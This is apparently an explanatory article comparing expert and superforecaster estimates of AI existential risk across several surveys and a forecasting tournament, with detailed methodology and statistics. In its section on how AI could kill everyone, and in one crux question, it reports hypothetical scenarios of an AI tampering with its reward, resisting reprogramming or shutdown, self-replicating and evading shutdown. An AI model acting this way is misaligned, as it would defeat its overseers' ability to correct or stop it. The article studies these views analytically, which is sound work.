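An obvious possible explanation is that a larger share of respondents worked at MIRI, whose researchers are known for their pessimism. Five of the 27 people who named an affiliation in Bensinger's survey worked there (19%), compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey (2%). Bensinger checked whether his MIRI colleagues had been especially likely to reply. They made up about 15% of the people he had invited, so they were only slightly overrepresented among respondents.

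The spreadsheet of anonymised answers that he published makes it possible to compare the groups:

| Affiliation given | Respondents | Median answer to the misalignment question |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 42.5% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 26% |
| FHI | 10 | 15% |
| None | 16, plus one who gave a range | 35% |

The five MIRI respondents were far more worried than the others, but they were too few to explain the median. Excluding them lowers the mean from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%.

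Some of the people who left their affiliation blank may also have worked at MIRI. Bensinger therefore also removed everyone who left it blank, and the median among the remaining 22 was still 26%. That probably removed too many people, since there is no reason to think most of them worked at MIRI. At most 12 could have, because 17 people at MIRI received the survey and five had identified themselves. Even if all 12 had replied and given the 12 highest answers among those who left their affiliation blank, the median for everyone else would have been 16.5%.

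Bensinger also invited staff at OpenAI and DeepMind and people who had recently left OpenAI, three groups that weren't on the 2020 list. The six respondents who named OpenAI had a lower median than the sample as a whole, so including them didn't raise the result. Former OpenAI staff might have raised it, but the spreadsheet doesn't identify them.

Whom Bensinger left out matters more. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* lists CSET, a Washington think tank that studies technology and security; the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and charities together; and Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. Bensinger observed that the 2020 sample contained fewer AI researchers and more organisations whose main concern was not AGI.

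His data suggest that this could have made a large difference. The 26 respondents who ticked only the box for technical safety research had a median of 35% on the misalignment question, compared with 16.5% for the ten who ticked only the box for governance or strategy. A survey that reached more governance researchers would probably have found a lower figure, although ten people is a small sample for estimating how much lower.

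The mix of organisations can't fully explain the difference, however. Sixteen of Bensinger's respondents named FHI, CHAI or Open Philanthropy, all of which Clarke and colleagues had also surveyed, and their median was 25%. Perhaps different people at these organisations replied. Clarke and colleagues haven't published their results by organisation, so outsiders can't check whether similar people answered differently in the two surveys.

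Selection into the field doesn't help to explain the gap. People who choose to work on AI risk may already be more worried about it than others, and in 2023 a commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objected to citing Bensinger's results without a warning about this bias. But the people who answered in 2020 had also chosen to work on AI risk or something close to it, and their median was 10%.

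### A list with 33 answers

Bensinger let respondents write in any probability, while Clarke and colleagues had theirs choose from a list of 33, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, and only two were above 90%.

Bensinger suspected that the list had lowered the answers. When a survey offers 14 options below 10%, respondents may assume that such answers are normal. An unsure respondent who settled for the middle of the list would have picked 20%. The low numbers also came first, and Bensinger had to scroll down three pages to see anything as high as 65%. He thought the order probably hadn't mattered much.

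Effects of this kind are plausible, and experiments on the wording of such questions have found large ones. But the list would have had to lower many people's answers. Only nine of the 43 numerical answers to the misalignment question were 10% or lower, so another 13 respondents would have had to drop to 10% or below to bring the median down to 10%. Even the 13 closest to 10% include five people who answered 30%. The list could have lowered someone's answer from 15% to 8%, but it is harder to believe that it cut so many answers by two thirds.

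The list may have had more influence on people without a settled view, of whom there were many. Its effect could also have combined with the difference in samples. A group that already leaned towards 15% or 20% would need to shift only slightly to end up with a median of 10%.

### How much is "drastically less"?

Clarke suggested that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though the organisers of both surveys meant roughly the same thing. The word "catastrophe" brings to mind ruins and mass death, and it is easier to believe that humanity will fail to make the most of its future.

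One respondent who answered 20% to both of Bensinger's questions complained that the phrase could describe either a destroyed world or a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still. This person would have given a lower number for the first meaning alone and a higher one if the second counted, and chose 20% as a compromise.

Bensinger hadn't specified how much had to be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. When readers asked afterwards, he said that losing 10% of all the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly count. Others pointed out that Toby Ord uses the term only when most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. Bensinger, unlike Ord, would therefore call it an existential catastrophe if humanity ended up with 60% of the value it could have had.

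Bensinger did not show respondents his threshold. He thought it would make little difference to people who expected a failure with AGI to destroy at least 98% of the future's value, but he conceded that he might include a number if he ran the survey again.

The 2020 definition in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was just as broad, since it also counted drastically worse futures that humanity survives. If the wording contributed to the gap, respondents probably reacted to the word "catastrophe" and paid less attention to the definition. Clarke thought some of them might have taken the word to mean extinction, since people often don't read clarifications.

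### Answering a known pessimist

Bensinger warned that he might have influenced the results. Respondents who had followed the argument under the Carlsmith draft had just read his case against low estimates and his claim that most specialists were above 10%. They could have started from that number, or wanted to avoid disappointing someone known to consider the risk high. Bensinger removed names from the spreadsheet before publishing it, so at least some respondents had told him who they were.

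Nobody knows how many recipients had seen the discussion. Those who had would also have seen Carlsmith defend 5% and Shah offer to bet against the prediction, so not everything they read supported a higher estimate. On the research question, which the argument was about, the most common answer was exactly 10%, given by ten people.

Social pressure can also lower estimates. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy while filling in a survey in August 2020, apparently the one by Clarke and colleagues, because of giving about 65% to things that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%. The researcher worried about making the community look weird but gave the honest figure anyway. Others may have lowered theirs. Bensinger believed such pressure helped explain why most published estimates by individuals were lower than his survey results. He thought people sound like sober scientists when they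 call a risk small but worth attention, and like cranks when they call it likely.

That may be true of estimates published under someone's own name. It works less well here because, as another reader pointed out, earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures. It would explain the gap between the two surveys only if people felt much freer to sound alarmed in May 2021 than in August 2020. Some may have, because Bensinger was the one asking.

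### Chance and the people who didn't reply

With only 44 respondents, the median could have come out high by luck. The individual answers make it possible to estimate how far off it might be. In a random sample, each person has a 50% chance of being below the true median of the whole group, so the number of people below it behaves like the number of heads in 44 coin tosses. This number is between 16 and 28 about 95% of the time:

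P(16 ≤ heads ≤ 28) ≈ 0.95

The true median should therefore lie between the 16th and 29th ranked answers, which are 20% and 50% for the misalignment question and 10% and 25% for the research question. These four limits stay the same whichever numbers we take from the ranges one respondent gave.

The 95% confidence interval for the 30% median runs from 20% to 50%, well above the 2020 median of 10%. The 2020 median has its own margin of error, which outsiders can't calculate without the individual answers. But a median of 10% means that at least half of respondents to the question gave 10% or less, whereas only 9 of 43 did so in May 2021. If all 75 respondents in 2020 answered the question, two random samples from the same group would differ this much well under 1% of the time. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, though it may have widened it.

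Neither group was a random sample, and worried people may have been more willing to reply to Bensinger. His survey was also much shorter than the other one, and he wondered whether it had attracted people who were busier or less interested in the subject.

The people who didn't reply would have to differ greatly from those who did to account for the whole difference. For the median among all 117 recipients to be 10%, at least 59 would need to put the risk at 10% or below. Nine of the 44 who replied did so (about a fifth), so at least 50 of the 73 who didn't reply (more than two thirds) would have to hold the same view.

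## What did the 2022 forecasting tournament find about AI risk?

The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Both are far below the medians of 10% and 30% from the 2020 and May 2021 surveys. But those surveys covered any existential catastrophe, at any time, and most of the people who answered them worked on AI safety or governance. The tournament's AI experts were a more mixed group, and there were only about 30 of them.

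### Who took part

In 2021, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament. Karger, now a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, explained their reasons in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Toby Ord had recently published his personal estimates of the main existential risks, and many people were citing them. Tetlock and Karger looked for a systematic survey of what a large group thought about all these risks, but couldn't find one.

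In their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers invited people who had studied existential risks "formally or informally" and encouraged anyone unsure of qualifying to apply anyway. They wanted at least three hours of work a week for three to four months and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on how much people contributed and how accurate they were.

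Karger described the experts as people who had published in their field or had a strong record in industry, for example in frontier AI research. Someone could therefore count as an AI expert without having worked on safety. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. According to his account on Astral Codex Ten, he also did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

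According to the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, about 42% of the experts across all risks, not just AI, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about AI, so this probably raised the experts' estimates. The report also found that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The work was slow. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited more than a week for comments, by which time they no longer remembered their reasoning well. They ended up doing less than they had planned.

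Karger suspects that selection also worked in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have preferred to spend those hours reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real, so those who signed up may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He was less concerned about selection among the experts, because their estimates were close to those in earlier expert surveys.

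The institute's published counts of superforecasters and experts conflict. Its overview, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, a total of 169, but the institute also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. The overview almost certainly swaps the two numbers. With 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, only one superforecaster would be missing from the AI results.

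### Four stages of forecasting

The tournament took place on an online platform and had four stages:

1. Participants made their first forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined a team of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and revised again.
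4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and made final changes.

Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about extinction and catastrophe. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers. (The experts' median answer was 2038 and the superforecasters' was 2050.)

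Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. They also voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers hoped that good arguments would bring the two sides together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much.

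### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people whose forecasts turn out to be right. That doesn't work for a question about 2100, because the prize would come too late to motivate forecasters, and nobody would be alive to receive it after an extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments are badly suited to the subject.

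The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for all questions about dates after 2030. This method rewards people for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants gave their own probability for each question, then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts.

Suppose the superforecasters' median for some disaster is 0.4% and the experts' is 3%. One participant privately believes that the risk is 10%, but predicts that the superforecasters will say 1% and the experts 3%. Another believes it is 0.5%, and predicts 0.5% for the superforecasters and 1% for the experts. A simple way to score them is to square each error and add the squares, so that the lower total wins:

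Participant who believes 10%: (1 − 0.4)² + (3 − 3)² = 0.36

Participant who believes 0.5%: (0.5 − 0.4)² + (1 − 3)² = 4.01

The participant who believes 10% wins easily. Neither person's own estimate enters the calculation.

The reasoning for using predictions of another group's median as a test of accuracy comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), where each forecaster makes only that one estimate. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if all three give the same number. A lazy forecaster would say zero, a quick search would suggest 100 million, and serious modelling would produce 500 million. The three could win by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can match her only by doing it too.

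The example assumes, as Karger and colleagues state, that forecasters expect everyone who works hard on the question to reach the same answer. On AI risk, people still gave very different answers after months of work. A participant could do well only by knowing what each group believed, regardless of which group was right.

Karger and colleagues also tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They had 1,284 people recruited online forecast things like oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. One group could win a bonus for accuracy, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had the same bonus awarded by lottery. On the main measure, the matching group was about as accurate as the accuracy group, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which took in the full range of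 outcomes each person thought possible, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but little evidence about whether the winners can forecast 80 years ahead.

### The forecasts

The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. Their threshold for extinction, a population below 5,000, would leave about one person in 1.6 million alive. Participants gave probabilities of extinction and of catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar reports these medians:

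| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high, although both numbers are tiny. Karger pointed out that the ratio matters most in a cost-benefit calculation, because someone who uses the experts' figure will value the same proportional cut in the risk eight times as highly. Checking whether the risk is below some acceptable level, such as 5%, requires the percentages themselves. He also warned that researchers know very little about how well people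 estimate small probabilities, and the public's answers changed enormously depending on how the institute asked for them.

Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction from AI by its median forecast for an AI catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought such a catastrophe was to end in extinction. This was about 18% for the superforecasters (0.38 ÷ 2.13) and 25% for the experts (3 ÷ 12). These are fairly close, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people at all.

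The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. But their median for extinction by nuclear war was only 0.074%, a fifth of their figure for extinction by AI. Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures implies, roughly, that they expected about one in 50 nuclear catastrophes to cause extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because people on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, but an AI could go looking for them.

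Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Participants could draw on scientists' estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but they had no comparable record for AI.

The two groups also mostly agreed on where extra effort should go. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. The experts gave the most to AI, but by the end of the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of it. The superforecasters may have thought AI was neglected in 2022 without thinking it was the greatest danger.

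### What if advanced AI arrives by 2070?

Someone might give a low estimate of extinction risk only because they expect advanced AI to arrive late. To test this, the organisers sent participants another survey after the tournament and asked them to assume that advanced AI, defined in two ways, would arrive by 2070. "AGI" meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely, or AI with an equally large effect on the world. "Transformative AI" meant that world economic output in some year would be more than 15% above its previous peak.

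| Median probability of extinction | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The figures with no assumption are lower than the main results because not everyone answered this survey. They are the fair baseline for the rest of the table. The superforecasters' estimate is more than four times their baseline when they assume AGI arrives by 2070.

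Even so, the median superforecaster gave a 99% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI is about nine times the superforecasters' with no assumption about timing, six times if AGI arrives by 2070, and only three times if transformative AI does by then. There were so few experts, and the numbers are so round, that the exact ratios deserve little weight, but other answers fit the same pattern. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, modestly earlier than the superforecasters' 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters only 2% to 3%. Both groups expected highly capable AI, but superforecasters doubted that it would transform the economy so suddenly.

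Superforecasters also placed more of the risk after 2100 than the experts did. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, they put the risk at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts put it at 6% and 7%.

A reader of Hadshar's post found the answers about AGI strange, and they are hard to reconcile with the dates. If the median superforecaster gives extinction a 1% chance when AGI arrives by 2070, and 0.225% overall, the chance of AGI by 2070 can't be higher than 22.5%:

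P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction | AGI by 2070)

0.225% ≥ 22.5% × 1%

Yet a median date of 2060 for advanced AI suggests better than even odds by 2070. The experts' answers are inconsistent in the same way, since 2% and 6% imply at most a one in three chance of AGI by 2070, but they expected advanced AI by 2046. The definitions explain some of this, because AI that can replace all human labour cheaply is harder to achieve than a list of capabilities. Medians of different questions can also be inconsistent with each other even when each person's answers are consistent. Some people probably picked 1% as a convenient small number.

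### The people who best predicted others

The participants with the highest reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group:

| Median for AI by 2100 | Top 16 superforecasters | All superforecasters | Top 5 AI experts | All AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |

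The five experts who best predicted other people's answers gave a median probability of extinction that was less than a tenth of the median for all the experts, and also below the median for all superforecasters. These lower estimates deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the future. There is some evidence that they are, but only over short periods.

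The institute raises the main objection. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may just have known each other's opinions.

This objection applies less directly to the five AI experts, who were not part of that community. But with only five people, the median is one person's answer. They may also have scored well because they already thought like superforecasters. People often assume that others see things roughly as they do. If experts make that assumption when predicting the views of a group whose median is 0.38%, one who thinks the risk is tiny will score well and one who puts it at 20% will score badly, even if 20% turns out to be right.

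Reciprocal scoring has a related weakness. A forecaster who knows something that nobody else knows gains nothing from it, because the others' answers won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues discuss this problem and propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Large teams help much less with the judgement that someone gains from years of building AI systems, because an expert can describe it to a team of superforecasters without convincing any of them.

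### How could AI kill everyone?

Each team summarized its arguments, and Hadshar collects the main ones. Karger cautions that participants wrote about a million words on AI, and that research assistants had to decide which arguments were important.

Many of the sceptics' arguments were about logistics. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact, so an AI would have to track down people in some of the remotest places on Earth to get the population below 5,000. Another team questioned why an AI would bother, since humans haven't exterminated raccoons, which are no threat to them, and villagers in Papua New Guinea would be no threat to an AI. The sceptics also expected people to fight back, so an AI that tried to take over mines and chip factories would have to deal with the armed forces of several nuclear powers.

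The more worried participants replied that an AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, self-copying nanobots, attacks on supply chains, and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. An AI might also improve its own design until it could do things that seem impossible now. One team imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself. After passing a test in which it has to start a nuclear war, it decides to prove itself by starting a real one.

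Some of their scenarios avoid the logistical problem because the AI isn't trying to kill anyone. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Either change would eventually reach people in the Sahara and uncontacted tribes without the AI having to search for them. The raccoon argument doesn't rule out these scenarios either, since humans have wiped out many harmless species by destroying their habitats.

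Participants also disagreed about whether an AI would have a reason to harm people. Sceptics saw none, and thought that an AI seeking resources might do better in space. The other side argued that an AI could harm people without ill will. In one team, the AI expert described a system that finds it easier to tamper with its own reward than to earn it. Anyone who noticed would want to reprogram it or shut it down, so the system would have to stop them.

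Several of the remaining arguments were about human choices. Sceptics expected people to keep AI away from anything as dangerous as nuclear weapons. They argued that a nuclear exchange involves long delays anyway, so a machine that decides in milliseconds would add risk and no benefit. The worried side answered that armed forces already want to respond faster to a suspected attack, and that people hand over control of many other things because it is efficient. Sceptics also hoped for regulation and for progress in safety research, which was attracting a lot of attention. One team countered with another forecasting contest, where people had underestimated AI's progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only safety-related one.

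Participants did not assign a probability to any of these scenarios. A team's summary can show which arguments its members made, but not how many believed each one or how much it affected their forecasts.

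## Have debate or later events shown which forecasters were right?

Neither debate nor later events have yet shown which forecasters were right. Months of paid argument in the tournament changed few people's minds, and an intensive follow-up in 2023 was little more effective. By mid-2025, some of the short-range questions had been resolved. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but people's accuracy on the short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

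### Why few people changed their minds

Even among the most active participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found, few changed their views.

In their 2025 journal paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing every clue about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong, as with forecasts about 2100.

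The paper cites two patterns in support. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. The first pattern could arise without bias, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is better evidence of bias, but a person can misjudge what opponents think and still be right about AI. Neither pattern explains why the sceptics didn't change their forecasts.

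Participants mostly blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster whose account appears on Astral Codex Ten, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion across too many questions by asking everyone to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, they began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected this person had similar doubts that never came up.

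Damien Laird, another participant, had often learned things and changed his mind in conversation but couldn't recall doing so in a comment thread, and he kept wanting to set up calls. Someone else described their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and would have preferred groups of three to five. Scott Alexander said that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

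If these complaints were right, people who spent longer on AI alone, and talked to each other, should have agreed more.

### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tried this in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of the 11 were superforecasters. They set these against 11 "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

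The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky on AI, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator present, and each had to summarise the other's views.

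The forecasters were predicting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year.

| Median probability of catastrophe | At the start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
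| 11 concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to about 20, only partly because of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the rest of the disagreement, because each side could list the other's best arguments fairly well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned side's case omitted the first claim on that side's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics' own case began with the opposite claim, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

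Estimates of extinction risk depend a lot on whether it is extinction or survival that requires several steps to all happen. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance. If extinction requires all five, its probability is about 3% (0.5⁵). If survival requires all five, the probability of extinction is about 97%. A sceptic who knew every other argument but had missed this one would not have understood why the other side's estimates were so high.

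In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger asked whether critics really believed that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, and said he saw no evidence for it. Nobody has tried it, so there is no evidence against it either. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed, and such people may be harder to persuade than most. For the same reason, the 20-point gap doesn't show how far apart forecasters are in general.

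Scholars who have worked with opponents on other subjects report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted and 24% said they hadn't, while most of the others said it was complicated. But one of those scholars credited the studies that the two sides had run together, and nobody can run an experiment to test a forecast about 2100.

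Another reader of the institute's summary thought the result should worry the concerned side. The reader reasoned that if a long argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough, and that people who have devoted their careers to AI safety have more reason to cling to it than superforecasters have to resist it. This is reasonable, but most evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

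### The search for a test by 2030

The organisers also asked participants to look for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. The risk if it didn't happen follows from those answers.

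In the report's example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7% if this doesn't happen, because the two possibilities have to average out to her present view:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

The crux that would do most to narrow the disagreement was close to Alice's. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

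The median concerned participant gave this finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it were made, the sceptics' median risk estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but this would barely reduce the gap of more than 20 percentage points between the two groups.

Mathematics also limits how much a sceptic can expect to raise their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. So the small expected convergence partly reflects the sceptics' initial confidence, and doesn't mean they would ignore evidence.

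Some of the most informative questions were about whether other people would change their minds. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk was 6% if highly respected alignment researchers changed their minds by 2030, and 32% if they didn't. The sceptics' median was 1% if superforecasters changed their minds, and 0.02% otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that such a change would mean surprising new information had come out, rather than just deferring to their peers.

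### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned side put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

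Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. That is probably right, but the organisers extended the period and widened the definition at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The wider definition included outcomes in which humanity remained numerous but miserable, which the original question excluded. Widening the definition only to include more deaths did little to narrow the disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

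The two sides also gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon afterwards AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned side's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

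Rosenberg and colleagues say they still want to explain why the sceptics expected a long interval between these two events. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many odd tasks would still require people. They also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants were thinking of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

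### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that presumably counts each date in a question separately. Four of the 38 concerned well-known tests of AI. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth test was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

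| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. The experts did better on all four tests, but these successes are not independent, because all four outcomes depended on rapid progress in language models. Anyone who underestimated that progress would probably have missed all four.

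Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, experts more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

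In both fields, the experts had expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which may be one reason the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster was less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

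The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as inaccurate ones. This is weak evidence about whose AI forecasts to trust, because the scores also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture, and someone could forecast those well but judge AI poorly.

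### From faster progress to catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that the experts, having been less wrong about AI progress, are also closer to the truth about the danger. To see why this doesn't follow directly, set aside catastrophes caused by weaker AI and split the risk in two:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | powerful AI by 2100)

In the 2023 project, the sceptics' median forecasts were roughly a 90% chance that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 and a 0.13% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. The concerned group's medians were roughly 88% and 23%, so the two sides disagree almost entirely about the second probability. An AI system's Olympiad medal is evidence that powerful AI will come sooner, but even complete certainty that it will arrive by 2100 would raise the sceptics' overall estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.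 The second probability depends on what goals AI systems will have, whether people can control them and whether they could kill everyone, none of which a mathematics contest tests.

Participants' conditional forecasts fit this reasoning. The sceptics' median risk estimate would be 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's would be 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

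Speed could still affect the last term indirectly. If powerful AI arrives early, researchers have less time to make it safe, and more years remain before 2100 in which something can go wrong. A sceptic who puts most of the risk after 2100 should move some of it into this century if they decide that everything will happen sooner. Alexander made the point about having less time for safety research, but doubted that people who put the risk of extinction at 0.4% were reasoning this way.

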